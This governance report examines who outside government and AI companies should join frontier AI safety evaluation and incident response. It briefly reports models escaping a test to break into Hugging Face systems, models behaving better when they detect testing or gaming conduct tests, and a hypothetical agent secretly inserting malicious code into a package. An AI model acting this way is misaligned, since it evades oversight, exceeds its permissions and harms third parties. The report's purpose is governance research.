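# Who Outside Government and the AI Companies Should Take Part in Frontier AI Safety Evaluation and Incident Response

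## What do safety evaluation and incident response involve, and why should outsiders take part?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day and the agents built on them. An agent is a system that plans and carries out multi-step tasks with little human help, using tools such as a web browser. "Frontier AI" has no fixed technical boundary. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the World Internet Conference, an international body based in China, defines the frontier by capability and sets no threshold for model size or computing power, because the boundary moves with the technology.

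Safety evaluation tests a model, its safeguards or its developer's practices to learn what harm could result and how well the safeguards prevent it. Evaluators typically give a model questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains that some tests measure what a model can do, such as hacking, and others look for bad conduct, such as lying or doing things nobody assigned. A third kind examines the developer's safety procedures. In red teaming, testers try to make a system fail or misbehave to find its weaknesses.

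An incident is an event in which an AI system causes or contributes to harm, such as an injury, a loss of property or a power grid outage. In a near miss, the system almost causes harm, but someone or something prevents it. Incident response is all the work that follows, from noticing the event to learning from it.

A stakeholder is anyone who can affect an activity or is affected by it. Stakeholder mapping means listing these parties and sorting them by stated criteria to decide who should do what. The lists quickly grow long. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites an engineering standard that uses the example of a self-driving car, whose stakeholders include pedestrians, taxi unions, parking enforcers and disability advocates. Mapping is harder for a general-purpose model because its developer often cannot tell where others will use it or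 whom it will affect. Sorting stakeholders therefore matters more than listing them, and the World Internet Conference proposes doing so by how much control each party has over the system, what information it can get, and how well it can respond.

Outside government and the developers, the main candidates are these:

- Specialist evaluators, such as the non-profits METR and SecureBio, test models or assess their risks as their main work.
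- Auditors check a developer's claims and practices against a stated standard, much as accountants check a company's books.
- Academic and independent researchers choose their own questions about AI systems and usually publish what they find.
- Insurers cover losses in return for a premium, which gives them a reason to find out how likely the losses are.
- Civil society organisations are non-profit bodies, independent of state and industry, that act for a cause or a group of people.
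- Affected communities are groups of people who bear, or are likely to bear, the harm an AI system causes.
- Deployers are organisations that use a developer's model in their own product or operations.
- Operators of systems that get hit run the networks and services that an AI system damages, sometimes without any dealings with its developer.

### The five steps of evaluation

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) divides an audit or evaluation into developing it, collecting the evidence and judging the evidence. This leaves out deciding what to look for beforehand and acting on the result afterwards, and much of the argument over outsiders concerns those two steps. Adding them gives five steps: choosing which risks and thresholds matter, designing tests, running them, interpreting the results, and deciding what follows.

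In older industries the threshold is often a probability of harm. Under American aviation guidance, which Ziosi and colleagues cite, failures that prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Frontier developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, which require certain safeguards once a model can do a certain dangerous thing. Such a threshold indicates that harm is possible but not how likely it is, which also depends on who might misuse the model and what defences are in place. Somebody still has to decide how much risk is tolerable and for whom, and people without any access to the model can have a well-founded view on that.

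Designing a test takes more specialised knowledge. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues describe how designers start with an account of how harm might occur, turn it into a question a test can plausibly answer, and then build the tasks and a method for drawing out the model's full ability. To test whether a model would help a novice make a dangerous pathogen, designers may need biologists to write questions and, in some cases, access to classified data. But much biological testing needs no security clearance, because designers can measure a less sensitive skill, such as how well the model troubleshoots laboratory methods.

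Evaluators need access and time. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside evaluators have reached models through an API, the interface through which software sends requests to a model. This lets them see how a model answers, but not how well the developer monitors its own agents in-house. Time is also short. According to NPR, SecureBio, which tests models' biological capabilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days with the Astra model before its release, narrowed the scope of its work, and got four days. According to a voluntary standard that several evaluation organisations have adopted, independent evaluations often need 20 business days or more.

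Evaluation results are hard to interpret. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that results hold outside the test setting. Some models also seem to detect when they are being tested and may behave better as a result. Thurnherr and colleagues regard the line between developing, running and interpreting an evaluation as blurred, because interpreting the results may require detailed knowledge of how the test was built. Outsiders who join only to interpret the results are therefore at a disadvantage.

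The developer usually takes the last step alone. In the procedure described by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large developers, a developer whose model crosses a threshold applies safeguards, tests them and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It is unclear what outsiders' findings contribute to that judgment. For the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, Stephen Casper and three co-authors collected 449 evaluation reports by state institutes, academics and evaluation organisations. They identified 179 findings of significant risk. For 154 of these (86%), they found no public record of a specific and proportionate response that the company attributed to the finding. A company may have fixed a fault without announcing it or crediting anyone, but outsiders cannot distinguish such a fix from a failure to act.

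An outsider who is useful at one step may therefore be of little use at another. The nine American auditing regimes that Stein and colleagues studied already divide the work by step. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in developing audits, collecting evidence and judging it. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies judge only the auditors. Public bodies are more involved where information is sensitive, where claims are costly to verify, and where risks are uncertain or could fall heavily on third parties. For advanced AI, Stein and colleagues propose that public bodies be directly involved in safety-critical tests that require access to the model's internals. They would leave many tests that don't need this access, along with security and governance audits, to private firms under public oversight. Their study records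 who does the auditing in each industry but did not measure whether the arrangement works, so it supports dividing the work by step more strongly than it supports any particular division.

### The seven steps of incident response

Responding to an incident calls for different means at each stage, and few organisations hold all of them.

| Step | What happens | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Someone notices that an AI system is causing harm or has nearly done so | Records of the system's activity, or sight of the damage |
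| Reporting | Whoever noticed tells the developer, an authority or both | A channel, and a definition of what to report |
| Containment | Developers and operators stop the harm from spreading | Control over the model, the accounts or the network |
| Warning those exposed | Those who know of the danger alert others whom it may reach | Knowledge of who they are, and freedom to tell them |
| Investigation | Investigators establish what happened and why | Records, the model itself, and staff who answer questions |
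| Remedy | Those responsible repair the fault and make good the loss | Power to change the system, and money |
| Learning | Developers, evaluators and authorities change tests, safeguards and rules | Findings that others can read and use |

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) uses "incident response" more narrowly, to mean containing, mitigating and recovering from an incident, and treats reporting as a separate mechanism. The separation makes sense because requiring companies to report incidents does not give a government the capacity to act on the reports. The narrower usage also keeps the developer in the central role. In the Forum's account, the developer's technical, legal and security teams lead the response, with help from outside lawyers, forensic consultants, cybersecurity contractors and, in serious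 cases, government agencies. A summary table lists affected parties among the actors, but the brief assigns them no task and includes no separate step for warning them.

That omission matters because people outside the developer can be the first to detect an incident and warn others. When OpenAI's models escaped the limits of an internal test in July 2026 and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the damage was on machines that OpenAI did not run. Operators can see such damage and isolate their own networks, but they cannot shut down someone else's model. An academic or a campaign group can neither isolate those networks nor shut down the model.

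The Frontier Model Forum argues that mandatory reporting should cover only clearly defined events, because a flood of minor reports would hide the serious ones, and that voluntary channels suit near misses better. But only participants learn from a voluntary exchange, and the Forum began its own with its member companies. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which compares nine cases from safety-critical industries, examines thresholds for mandatory reporting together with voluntary channels, whether reporters can stay anonymous, and what happens after a report arrives. Among the 24 countries that the World Internet Conference assessed, about 40% had relatively stable arrangements for emergency response and later review, and only about a quarter had them for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

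### Who does the work at the end of 2026

Developers do most safety evaluation, and state institutes do the next largest share. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reported in November 2026 that much of the testing still takes place inside the companies that build the models, and that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all run their own evaluation programmes. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, Britain's AI Security Institute describes the team it has built since November 2023 as among the largest in the world.

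A small group of outside evaluators comes next, and they often depend on the developers' cooperation. According to METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, METR evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026 in partnership with their developers, and the DeepSeek and Qwen models in 2025 without company involvement. Some of these organisations are becoming embedded evaluators, whose staff work inside a developer for a period. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the first to sign such terms with OpenAI.

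### Why include outsiders

Without outsiders, a developer designs, runs and interprets the tests of its own product. It has an interest in a favourable result, and the public has no independent way to check. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) says third parties scrutinise consumer goods, company accounts and food supply chains more rigorously. Developers accept part of the argument for outside evaluation. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) grants that outside assessments may help to confirm safety claims and add independence of method, and OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) calls them critical to the safety ecosystem. Using outside evaluators reduces the conflict of interest but does not remove it, because an evaluator who hopes for further access has a reason to be lenient. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us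 all*, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who wrote laws on the subject, says evaluators have told her this.

Harm also falls on people who had no part in the decision to release a model. The developer gains from an early release, while a hospital or website owner that has no contract with the developer may bear the loss. Economists call this an externality, and Stein and colleagues treat it as a reason for public intervention. This argument alone supports giving people at risk a say in which risks are tolerable, a right to a warning and a claim to a remedy, but it is not evidence that they would be good at running tests.

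The argument for including outsiders is that the necessary knowledge is dispersed. A general-purpose model can cause problems in biology, banking or mental health care, and no single company employs experts in everything its model touches. Guidelines from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, list privacy, mental health, cybersecurity, bias and physical safety among the skills that evaluation requires, Jefferson Public Radio reports. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks companies to admit several evaluation organisations with different expertise and to let them publish their disagreements. There is some direct evidence that outside reviewers help. Charnock and colleagues recount that a single METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring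 its own agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. One pilot cannot show how often an outsider would find something, or whether an insider with the same freedom would have found it too.

### What outsiders cost

Every person with access is another route by which information can leak. That information may be dangerous, such as a working method for getting a model to help with a weapon, or merely valuable to competitors. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) identifies a tension between the evaluators' need for enough access to the system and its context to do the job and the owner's wish to keep both private. Evaluators on a developer's premises may also come across secrets unrelated to their task. Supervising and vetting evaluators, limiting what they take away, and giving different audiences different versions of the findings all reduce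 the danger. Under the scheme in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), the assessed company and the oversight body would receive the full report. A business that uses the model would learn how the model performs in that business's setting but none of the developer's trade secrets, and the public would get a statement of the scope, result and limitations.

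The second drawback of outside participation is delay. Twenty business days is about a month, which is a long time to hold back a product in a competitive market, and developers' staff must set aside other work to brief the outside evaluators. During an incident, even a few hours matter. An outsider who first has to negotiate a contract and learn the system will slow containment, although they may be valuable in the investigation a week later. Agreeing the terms of access beforehand, as Charnock and colleagues recommend, removes some of this delay.

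Outsiders can also blur responsibility. If a developer releases a model after an evaluator has found nothing alarming and the model then does harm, each can blame the other. Bauer-Kahan warns of testing as a performance to reassure the public. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, a critique on an online forum, argues that evaluators assume companies may proceed until somebody proves a system dangerous, which puts the burden of proof on the public. It quotes the British institute's own admission that its evaluations are not comprehensive assessments of a system's safety. This is a serious objection to any arrangement that allows release by default, but a weaker one to outside testing, because if the law made developers prove that their systems were safe, somebody independent would still have to check the proof.

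The World Internet Conference proposes assigning duties according to the control each party actually has over models, permissions and uses. On that principle, the developer still decides whether to release a model and is responsible for that decision, while an evaluator is responsible for the accuracy of its own report.

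## How can the non-state actors be categorised?

The eight groups listed earlier are kinds of organisation or person. Knowing that someone is an academic or an insurer does not tell a developer whom to call first in an emergency, or a regulator whose report to trust. Researchers in management, auditing and town planning have sorted people by other criteria, such as power, independence or how much say they get. Writers on AI have borrowed several of these schemes. Each suits a particular question and can mislead when used for a different one.

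### Who counts as a stakeholder

A stakeholder, broadly defined, is anyone who can affect an activity or is affected by it. The classic form of this definition comes from R. Edward Freeman's *Strategic Management* (1984), which applied it to organisations and their objectives. Meeting either condition is enough, so the definition covers both an insurer that can refuse to cover a developer and a patient whose clinic loses its records to a runaway AI agent. Mitchell, Agle and Wood observe in *Toward a Theory of Stakeholder Identification and Salience* (1997) that it excludes only people who have neither power over the organisation nor any claim on it or relationship with it. Frontier models reach so many people that the definition excludes almost nobody.

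Other scholars have defined stakeholders more narrowly. Mitchell and colleagues list more than two dozen definitions from 1963 to 1995. The earliest, from a Stanford memo, defines stakeholders as the groups without whose support the organisation would cease to exist. This includes an AI developer's investors and cloud suppliers but not an injured user. The management scholar Max Clarkson instead defined a stake as something a person can lose. He separated voluntary risk-bearers, who have invested something in a firm, from involuntary ones, whom the firm's activities put at risk. Hugging Face was an involuntary risk-bearer when OpenAI's models broke into its systems in July 2026. Clarkson's definition includes the injured user but excludes a university researcher who could expose a dangerous fault but has nothing to lose.

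A narrow definition can therefore determine who takes part before anyone has discussed what they would do. Freeman's broader definition avoids this, but it produces a list too long to act on. The list also has to include people who have no dealings with the developer yet, since most of the people a model will harm have none until the harm occurs. Mitchell and colleagues argue that a potential relationship can matter as much as an actual one.

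### Power, legitimacy and urgency

Managers often begin by sorting parties on a grid of power and interest. They score each party high or low on how much it could influence a project and how much it cares about the outcome, which gives four boxes. Parties with high power and high interest get close attention. Managers keep the powerful but uninterested satisfied, keep the interested but weak informed, and monitor the rest. The grid is a quick way for managers to ration their time, but in practice "interest" tends to mean concern that someone already shows. A pharmacy customer who doesn't know that an AI agent could reach her prescription shows none, so managers put her in the box that gets the least attention, however much she stands to lose.

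Mitchell and colleagues found that no single attribute reliably identifies the parties that matter to a firm, so they used three: the party's power to influence the firm, the legitimacy of its relationship with the firm, and the urgency of its claim. *Participatory Approaches in AI Development and Governance* (Jauhar, Phalnikar and colleagues, 2024) explains these terms for use in AI projects. Power is the ability to impose one's will on another. Legitimacy means that a party's influence seems justified even to those who have to yield to it. Urgency is how soon a claim needs an answer, either because time is short or the relationship is at stake.

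The three attributes combine into seven types. Mitchell and colleagues predict that a party's salience, meaning the priority managers give its claims, rises with the number of attributes it has.

| What the party has | Type | Predicted priority |
|---|---|---|
| Power only | Dormant | Low |
| Legitimacy only | Discretionary | Low |
| Urgency only | Demanding | Low |
| Power and legitimacy | Dominant | Moderate |
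| Power and urgency | Dangerous | Moderate |
| Legitimacy and urgency | Dependent | Moderate |
| All three | Definitive | High |

The right-hand column is a forecast of which classes managers will attend to, and Mitchell and colleagues state that they do not argue which classes managers should attend to. Anyone who uses the table to decide whom to invite would be excluding parties because managers are expected to neglect them. The attributes also depend on perception, since a party may consider itself legitimate when managers do not. Parties also move between types as circumstances change.

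Jauhar and colleagues, who work at an Indian legal think-tank and a research centre at IIT Madras, add a fourth criterion, harm, which they take from the project-management researcher Gloria Miller. It measures how badly a project could damage a party's interests. One of their examples is software that predicts whether prisoners awaiting trial will commit further crimes. Judges have legitimacy because they make the decision, and experts in prediction have it because they can judge whether the software's output is valid. Civil society groups that can represent the prisoners qualify because the prisoners could suffer direct harm and their claim is urgent. Jauhar and colleagues concede that such labels are subjective, but doubt that this matters much as long as the party is included under one of them. That is reasonable for a public consultation with room for everyone, but less so where places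 are scarce, as they are for evaluators working inside a developer.

### Independence from the developer

Auditors can be categorised by their relationship to the company they audit. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) sets out the three conventional classes. In a first-party audit, a company audits its own products. In a second-party audit, a party to a contract with the company, or someone that party hires, audits the company, typically to check that it has kept to the contract. A city might conduct one before buying face recognition software. In a third-party audit, an ostensibly independent body conducts the audit, usually against standards fixed beforehand.

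The third class is broad enough to include both the American drug regulator examining a medical AI tool before sale and a non-profit that Facebook hired to assess its effect on human rights in Myanmar. Raji and colleagues therefore distinguish internal oversight, by people with a job or contract at the audited company, from external oversight, by people with neither. A third-party auditor hired by the developer counts as internal under this distinction. External overseers include academics, journalists and campaigners who test a product uninvited.

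Raji and colleagues note that uninvited testing is not conventionally considered an audit, although they credit it with some of the most striking findings of algorithmic bias. America's National Institute of Standards and Technology regularly tested face recognition for years without measuring differences between demographic groups. It began measuring them only after the Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy group, had published its own audit. The institute then found that some systems misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times more often than white men.

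Other papers use the same terms differently. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) classes every contractor of the developer as a second party and reserves "third party" for organisations with no contract. Under this stricter definition, METR's work under its agreement with OpenAI is second-party, although the older convention counts it as third-party. When METR tested DeepSeek's models without the company's involvement, it was a third party under the stricter definition and an external overseer in Raji and colleagues' terms. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) counts an outside assessment as an audit only if the auditor has formal access to the system and reaches a definite outcome, such as a pass or fail.

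The label "third-party" is therefore not very informative without an account of who chose the evaluator, who paid, who set the scope and who may publish. Raji and colleagues tabulate ten American third-party schemes, covering areas from toys to clinical trials. In six, the audited company selects and pays the auditor, and in four a regulator does. When the company also decides the scope and access, and little is required after the audit, they think the audit may work no differently from one the company carries out itself.

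More independent evaluators often have less access. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) points out that a company's own auditors can see internal documents and data but may not be seen as independent, while outsiders may have to rely on public data. Embedding is meant to give evaluators inside access without making them employees, but the agreement that grants this access also ties them to the developer.

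### How much say people get

Sherry Arnstein, a specialist in citizen participation who had advised the US federal housing department, instead considered whether people whom officials invite to take part can change anything. Her article *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) describes eight rungs of participation. On the lowest two, manipulation and therapy, officials use the meeting to win people over or treat their objections as an ailment to cure. On the next three, informing, consultation and placation, people hear the plans and may speak, but cannot make anyone act on what they say. Only the top three rungs give them power over the decision, with a share of it under partnership, most of it under delegated power, and all of it under citizen control.

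Arnstein's ladder is useful against vague claims of inclusion. *Who's at stake?* (Taylor, Vollmer and colleagues, 2025) examines 194 government documents to find out which roles the word "stakeholder" creates or denies. According to the paper, the word signals engagement with people beyond government and the technology companies in British technology policy. On the ladder, a developer that publishes its test results informs people, and one that surveys patients about risk consults them. A patients' representative with a vote on release would be a partner.

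Expert evaluators also belong on the ladder, and not always far above the public. A developer that hears their findings and then decides alone has consulted them. Their expertise may make their advice harder to dismiss but does not give them a share in the decision.

Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025) propose a shorter ladder for people who influence AI systems and are affected by them but are not their main users. Its three rungs are being informed, consent and agency, and each builds on the one below. One type they describe is the reluctant data contributor. Someone whose work or records helped to train a model without her knowledge has not reached the first rung, so asking for her views on the model's safety tests would skip informing her and getting her consent.

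### Control, information and capacity to respond

The World Internet Conference turns its criteria of control, information and capacity to respond into duties for each party. Its report of November 2026 has a table with five groups:

- Government bodies set requirements for high-risk uses and coordinate responses across departments.
- Businesses keep records, provide the conditions for evaluation and correct faults. Those that develop models and those that apply them have separate lists of tasks.
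- Research institutions, specialist evaluation bodies and standards organisations develop methods, test independently and help to assess how severe an incident is. They should also disclose uncertainties and conflicts of interest.
- International organisations align standards, connect contacts across borders and support joint exercises.
- The public, users and civil society organisations provide "feedback and oversight": they report signs of risk and actual effects, and take part in public oversight.

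This categorisation is more practical for planning than the salience model because it lists tasks for every group. However, it has no row for insurers and no obvious place for the operator of a network that somebody else's agent attacks, since the tasks for businesses concern companies that build or apply AI. The last row also groups a single injured user with civil society organisations, which may employ lawyers and engineers.

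Feedback belongs around the middle of Arnstein's ladder. The World Internet Conference wants reporting channels that are easy to reach, give people a reply and protect their privacy. This is more than many people have now, but it does not give them a right to an investigation or a remedy. It is fair to ask little of people who have no control over a model, but that does not reduce what they are owed, and they may have the strongest claim to a warning.

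### A list from lay people's answers

Contributors to the World Internet Conference's report include developers such as Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Tencent, along with universities and standards bodies. *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) instead builds a list from the answers of people with no professional link to the technology. The researchers chose ten kinds of harm from generative AI in news media, including misinformation, unemployment and addiction.

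In a first survey, 40 Americans each read three short stories written by GPT-4 about such harms five years in the future. After each story, they named up to four people or organisations that could prevent the harm and said what each should do. Barnett and colleagues merged duplicates and removed suggestions that no policy could implement, such as families holding interventions for relatives. This left 228 pairs of an actor and an action, covering 12 groups of actors and 41 kinds of action. In a second survey, 86 other Americans rated how much they agreed with the proposals and what priority each deserved.

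| Group | Share of the 228 pairs | Share of the top-priority pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Government | 27% | 10% |
| Technology companies | 26% | 22% |
| News publishers | 21% | 36% |
| Schools | 9% | 18% |

The top-priority pairs are the five that scored highest for each harm. Government was the most common answer to who should act, but people gave higher priority to what publishers, technology companies and schools could do. Local communities accounted for 3% of the pairs and ranked in the bottom five for every harm. Non-governmental organisations also received low ratings.

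These rankings are weak evidence about frontier AI safety. The samples were small, came from an online survey platform and did not represent the American public. Raters agreed with nearly everything, averaging 5.65 out of 7, so the order depends on modest differences. Barnett and colleagues also asked who should act, not who should have a say. A low score for local communities may mean that people do not want to burden them with the work, and it is no reason to exclude them from decisions about which risks are tolerable.

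The answers are more informative about how people divide responsibility. For fake news, respondents wanted technology companies and publishers to prevent its creation, social media companies to stop its spread, and government to punish offenders. Unions and employers came up only for unemployment. People evidently looked for whoever was close to each harm, so a survey about a cyberattack or a poisoning would produce a different list.

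### Six actors before and during an incident

A hypothetical case shows how quickly actors' positions change. A developer is about to release an agent that can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. After release, one customer's agent exceeds its instructions and secretly inserts malicious code into an open-source package that a volunteer maintains and thousands of services use. One of those services handles prescriptions for a pharmacy, and a user receives the wrong dose.

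The table applies the salience model from the viewpoint of the developer's managers. A party has power if it can make the developer change course or if the developer cannot act without it. It has legitimacy if the developer would accept its claim as proper, and urgency if delay would make matters much worse.

| Actor | Before release | During the incident |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluator | **Dependent.** It has an agreed role and little time before launch, but cannot stop the release. | **Discretionary.** Its role continues, but containment does not wait for its findings. |
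| Academic | **Discretionary.** The developer respects her expertise and can ignore her advice. | **Discretionary.** Nothing in her position has changed. |
| Insurer | **Dominant.** It covers the developer and can raise the price or refuse to renew. | **Definitive.** Losses are mounting, and the developer wants it to pay for the response. |
| Rights organisation | **Discretionary.** It has a recognised cause but no deadline and no hold over the developer. | **Dependent.** Injured people have asked it for help and need answers now. |
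| Open-source maintainer | **Not on the map.** The developer does not know who he is. | **Definitive.** The developer needs him to withdraw the poisoned version of the package. |
| Injured user | **Not on the map.** Nobody knows yet whom the agent will harm. | **Dependent.** Her doctors need the facts quickly, and she cannot compel anyone to supply them. |

Five of the six actors change type. The maintainer moves furthest, from being absent to holding the top rank, so a developer that had based its emergency contact list on the pre-release column would not have his number. The evaluator drops in rank while the developer's staff are busy with containment, then rises again when the investigation begins, because it needs the agent's activity records before someone deletes them. All six would have met Freeman's definition of a stakeholder from the start, since each could affect the developer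 or be harmed by its product, but the definition would not have shown the developer which of them to call.

Small changes in the facts can change an actor's category. If the evaluator's contract lets it publish a warning without permission, it arguably has power before release and becomes a definitive stakeholder. An academic who has found the same fault and threatens to publish a working attack the next morning has power and urgency but has lost legitimacy in the developer's eyes, so she is a "dangerous" stakeholder under the model.

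The injured user's position is the least secure. If the developer denies that its agent caused the error, its managers will see her claim as urgent but not legitimate. She then becomes a demanding stakeholder, whom managers are predicted to give low priority, although her injury is the same. The pharmacy's managers would rank her differently because she is their customer and they may owe her a duty of care. Categorising stakeholders only from the developer's position can therefore miss obligations that others have towards her.

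### What each scheme leaves out

Schemes that categorise actors by power tend to put injured people last. Companies' own audits follow a similar pattern. Raji and colleagues say these audits prioritise, at most, the concerns of regulators and customers, mainly to reduce the risk of liability. Makers of policing software attend to the police who buy it, while the people the police watch may want something else. Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition, describes affected non-users, along with end-users and the public, as integral to developing AI ethically, and warns that ignoring differences in power can increase harm.

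Jauhar and colleagues decide when each party should contribute by considering urgency first, expertise second and power last, so a powerful party gets priority only if it also has an urgent claim or relevant knowledge. They doubt that this will happen in practice, because powerful parties have more control over the process and will get involved regardless. Their ranking is more useful for checking a finished list of participants than for predicting who will take part.

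Sorting by harm gives priority to the injured user but does not establish who is competent to respond to her injury. She knows what happened to her and how serious it was, but that does not equip her to work out from activity records why the agent exceeded its instructions. Harm is also hard to assess in advance. *Ethical risk for AI* (Douglas, 2025) offers some help by treating dependence as a source of risk. A person is exposed if she relies on someone who makes decisions about an AI system and may fail in their responsibilities towards her. By that standard, a developer could identify pharmacy patients as a group at risk before release without knowing their names.

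Competence and need are separate grounds for taking part. *Identify stakeholder knowledge and needs*, guidance from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, distinguishes people whose knowledge is useful in designing a system from people whose needs it must meet, and recommends involving both. Jauhar and colleagues suggest a way to combine the two groups over time, based on the political theorist Jon Elster's "hourglass" proposal for constitution-making, in which the public participates widely at the start and end and a small assembly deliberates in between. Applied to safety evaluation, this would mean wide participation in choosing the risks and thresholds, specialists designing and running the tests, and wide participation again in deciding what to do about the results.

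The hourglass is a sensible default, but Jauhar and colleagues warn against pushing the comparison with constitutions too far. They also allow exceptions, so a non-expert with crucial information about a technical stage should contribute during that stage. For example, a nurse who knows how staff actually enter prescriptions could correct a badly designed test before anyone runs it. Incident response fits the hourglass less well. Warning people and agreeing on a remedy need wide involvement, but the warning may have to go out within hours, while specialists are still containing the damage.

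Categorising actors by their independence or by how much say they have also has limits. An uninvited tester may be wholly independent but incompetent. A higher rung on Arnstein's ladder is not better for every task. A panel of citizens might properly share the decision on how much risk a hospital should accept from AI agents, but letting it vote on which server to disconnect would make nobody safer. Miller (2022) matched the people involved in an AI project with what each should answer for, but notes that her model is conceptual and that she has not validated it on real projects. The pharmacy example is equally untested. Such maps help people notice whom they have forgotten, but do not prove that including them will improve a test or shorten an incident.

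### Several roles in one organisation

*Who or what should be considered stakeholders for AI-enabled systems?*, a British guide to AI in defence, categorises stakeholders by role: creators, operators, executors, decision subjects, data subjects and examiners. Executors act on a system's output, decision subjects bear the results, and examiners check the system. One organisation can have several of these roles at once, whereas users of most of the other schemes may be tempted to put each organisation in only one category.

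Hugging Face, an example outside defence, has two roles. It operated systems that OpenAI's models attacked, and it hosts test datasets that researchers share for safety evaluation. The World Internet Conference uses those datasets as evidence of how well prepared a country is. A serious attack on Hugging Face could therefore both harm the company and disrupt other people's testing. In the invented case, the pharmacy's software supplier is the operator of a damaged system. If it also runs the developer's model in its own product, it is a deployer with duties towards the patient.

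Roles can also conflict. An academic who tests models uninvited may later sign a contract with the developer. Her skills stay the same, but she moves from external to internal oversight and may lose the freedom to publish. An insurer could cover both a developer and a pharmacy that uses the developer's model. If a patient is then given the wrong dose, the insurer has money at stake whichever company is at fault. If it also hires the investigators, the patient has good reason to ask for different ones.

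## On what terms should specialist evaluators work inside AI companies?

An evaluator that works inside an AI company can see records and unreleased models that outsiders cannot. In return, it accepts conditions on where it looks, whom it questions and what it publishes. Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed such conditions with outside organisations in autumn 2026, and the conditions differ in ways that affect how far a reader can rely on the results.

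### What evaluators and auditors do

Evaluators often have to work out how to answer the questions they start with about danger. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes three investigations that METR would carry out inside AI developers. METR would analyse incidents in which a developer's own agents misbehaved, and consider whether training may be hiding evidence of something worse. It would test whether those agents could do serious harm undetected. It would also estimate how much AI speeds up the developer's research, since faster research leaves less time to prepare for new dangers.

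An auditor starts from a claim or a rule. If a developer says only a few named employees can copy its models, an auditor can inspect the access records and report whether that is true. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes audits with deep access to non-public information, to examine deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to AI. The audits would cover the whole company, because a model can cause harm inside it before any customer uses it.

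Auditors need something definite to check, and for some risks there is nothing definite yet. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing for herself, argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature for the risk of losing control over AI. She says that companies do not make structured claims about this risk that someone could cleanly confirm or refute, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. A good score on a test of a model's conduct may only mean that the model learned in training to game the test. An auditor could therefore confirm that a developer ran every test it had promised, and still nobody would know whether passing them made the model safe.

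Auditors are therefore better suited to checking security, governance and whether companies keep their promises, while loss of control needs evaluators who can follow a lead and change their methods. One organisation can do both kinds of work. METR also reviews the risk reports in which Anthropic argues that its models are acceptably safe, which is closer to auditing because there is a written argument to check. In May 2026, METR published an original and an updated review of one such report, and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public report in line with the changes the update anticipated (METR, 2026).

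*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk et al., 2024) surveyed 76 experts in fields such as AI safety, critical infrastructure, weapons of mass destruction and discrimination, who rated 27 possible measures. Third-party audits of models before release were among the three that stood out, with more than 60% agreement in each of four risk areas. Because these are opinions about what would work, given about two years before the embedding agreements, they support having outside audits but don't show what access or publishing rights an auditor needs.

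### Four levels of assurance

How far a favourable audit can be trusted depends heavily on how much the auditors had to take the company's word for. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | What auditors examine | Access and reliance on the company | What a reader can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly a particular system | Auditors rely heavily on information the company provides | The system has the properties described, if that information is right |
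| AAL-2 | Risks across the company as well as its systems | More non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements | The company's practices have had some independent checking too |
| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Auditors take fewer assumptions for granted | The conclusion is firmer, but serious deception remains possible |
| AAL-4 | The same full range | Auditors can test whether the company is deceiving them | The company has not misled the auditors about anything material |

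*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends AAL-1 as the baseline for frontier AI generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January 2026, it considered AAL-1 the peak of existing practice and the top two levels not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. So no auditor can currently rule out that a determined company has hidden something important.

The levels grade confidence in a finding, whether or not the finding is favorable, so a company could do badly in an AAL-2 audit. Findings also go out of date, because a developer can change a model or the software around it within days. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore recommends that each conclusion state the assumptions it depends on and lapse when they no longer hold. It also proposes periodic deep reviews of slow-moving matters such as governance, with an extra review triggered by a new release or a serious incident.

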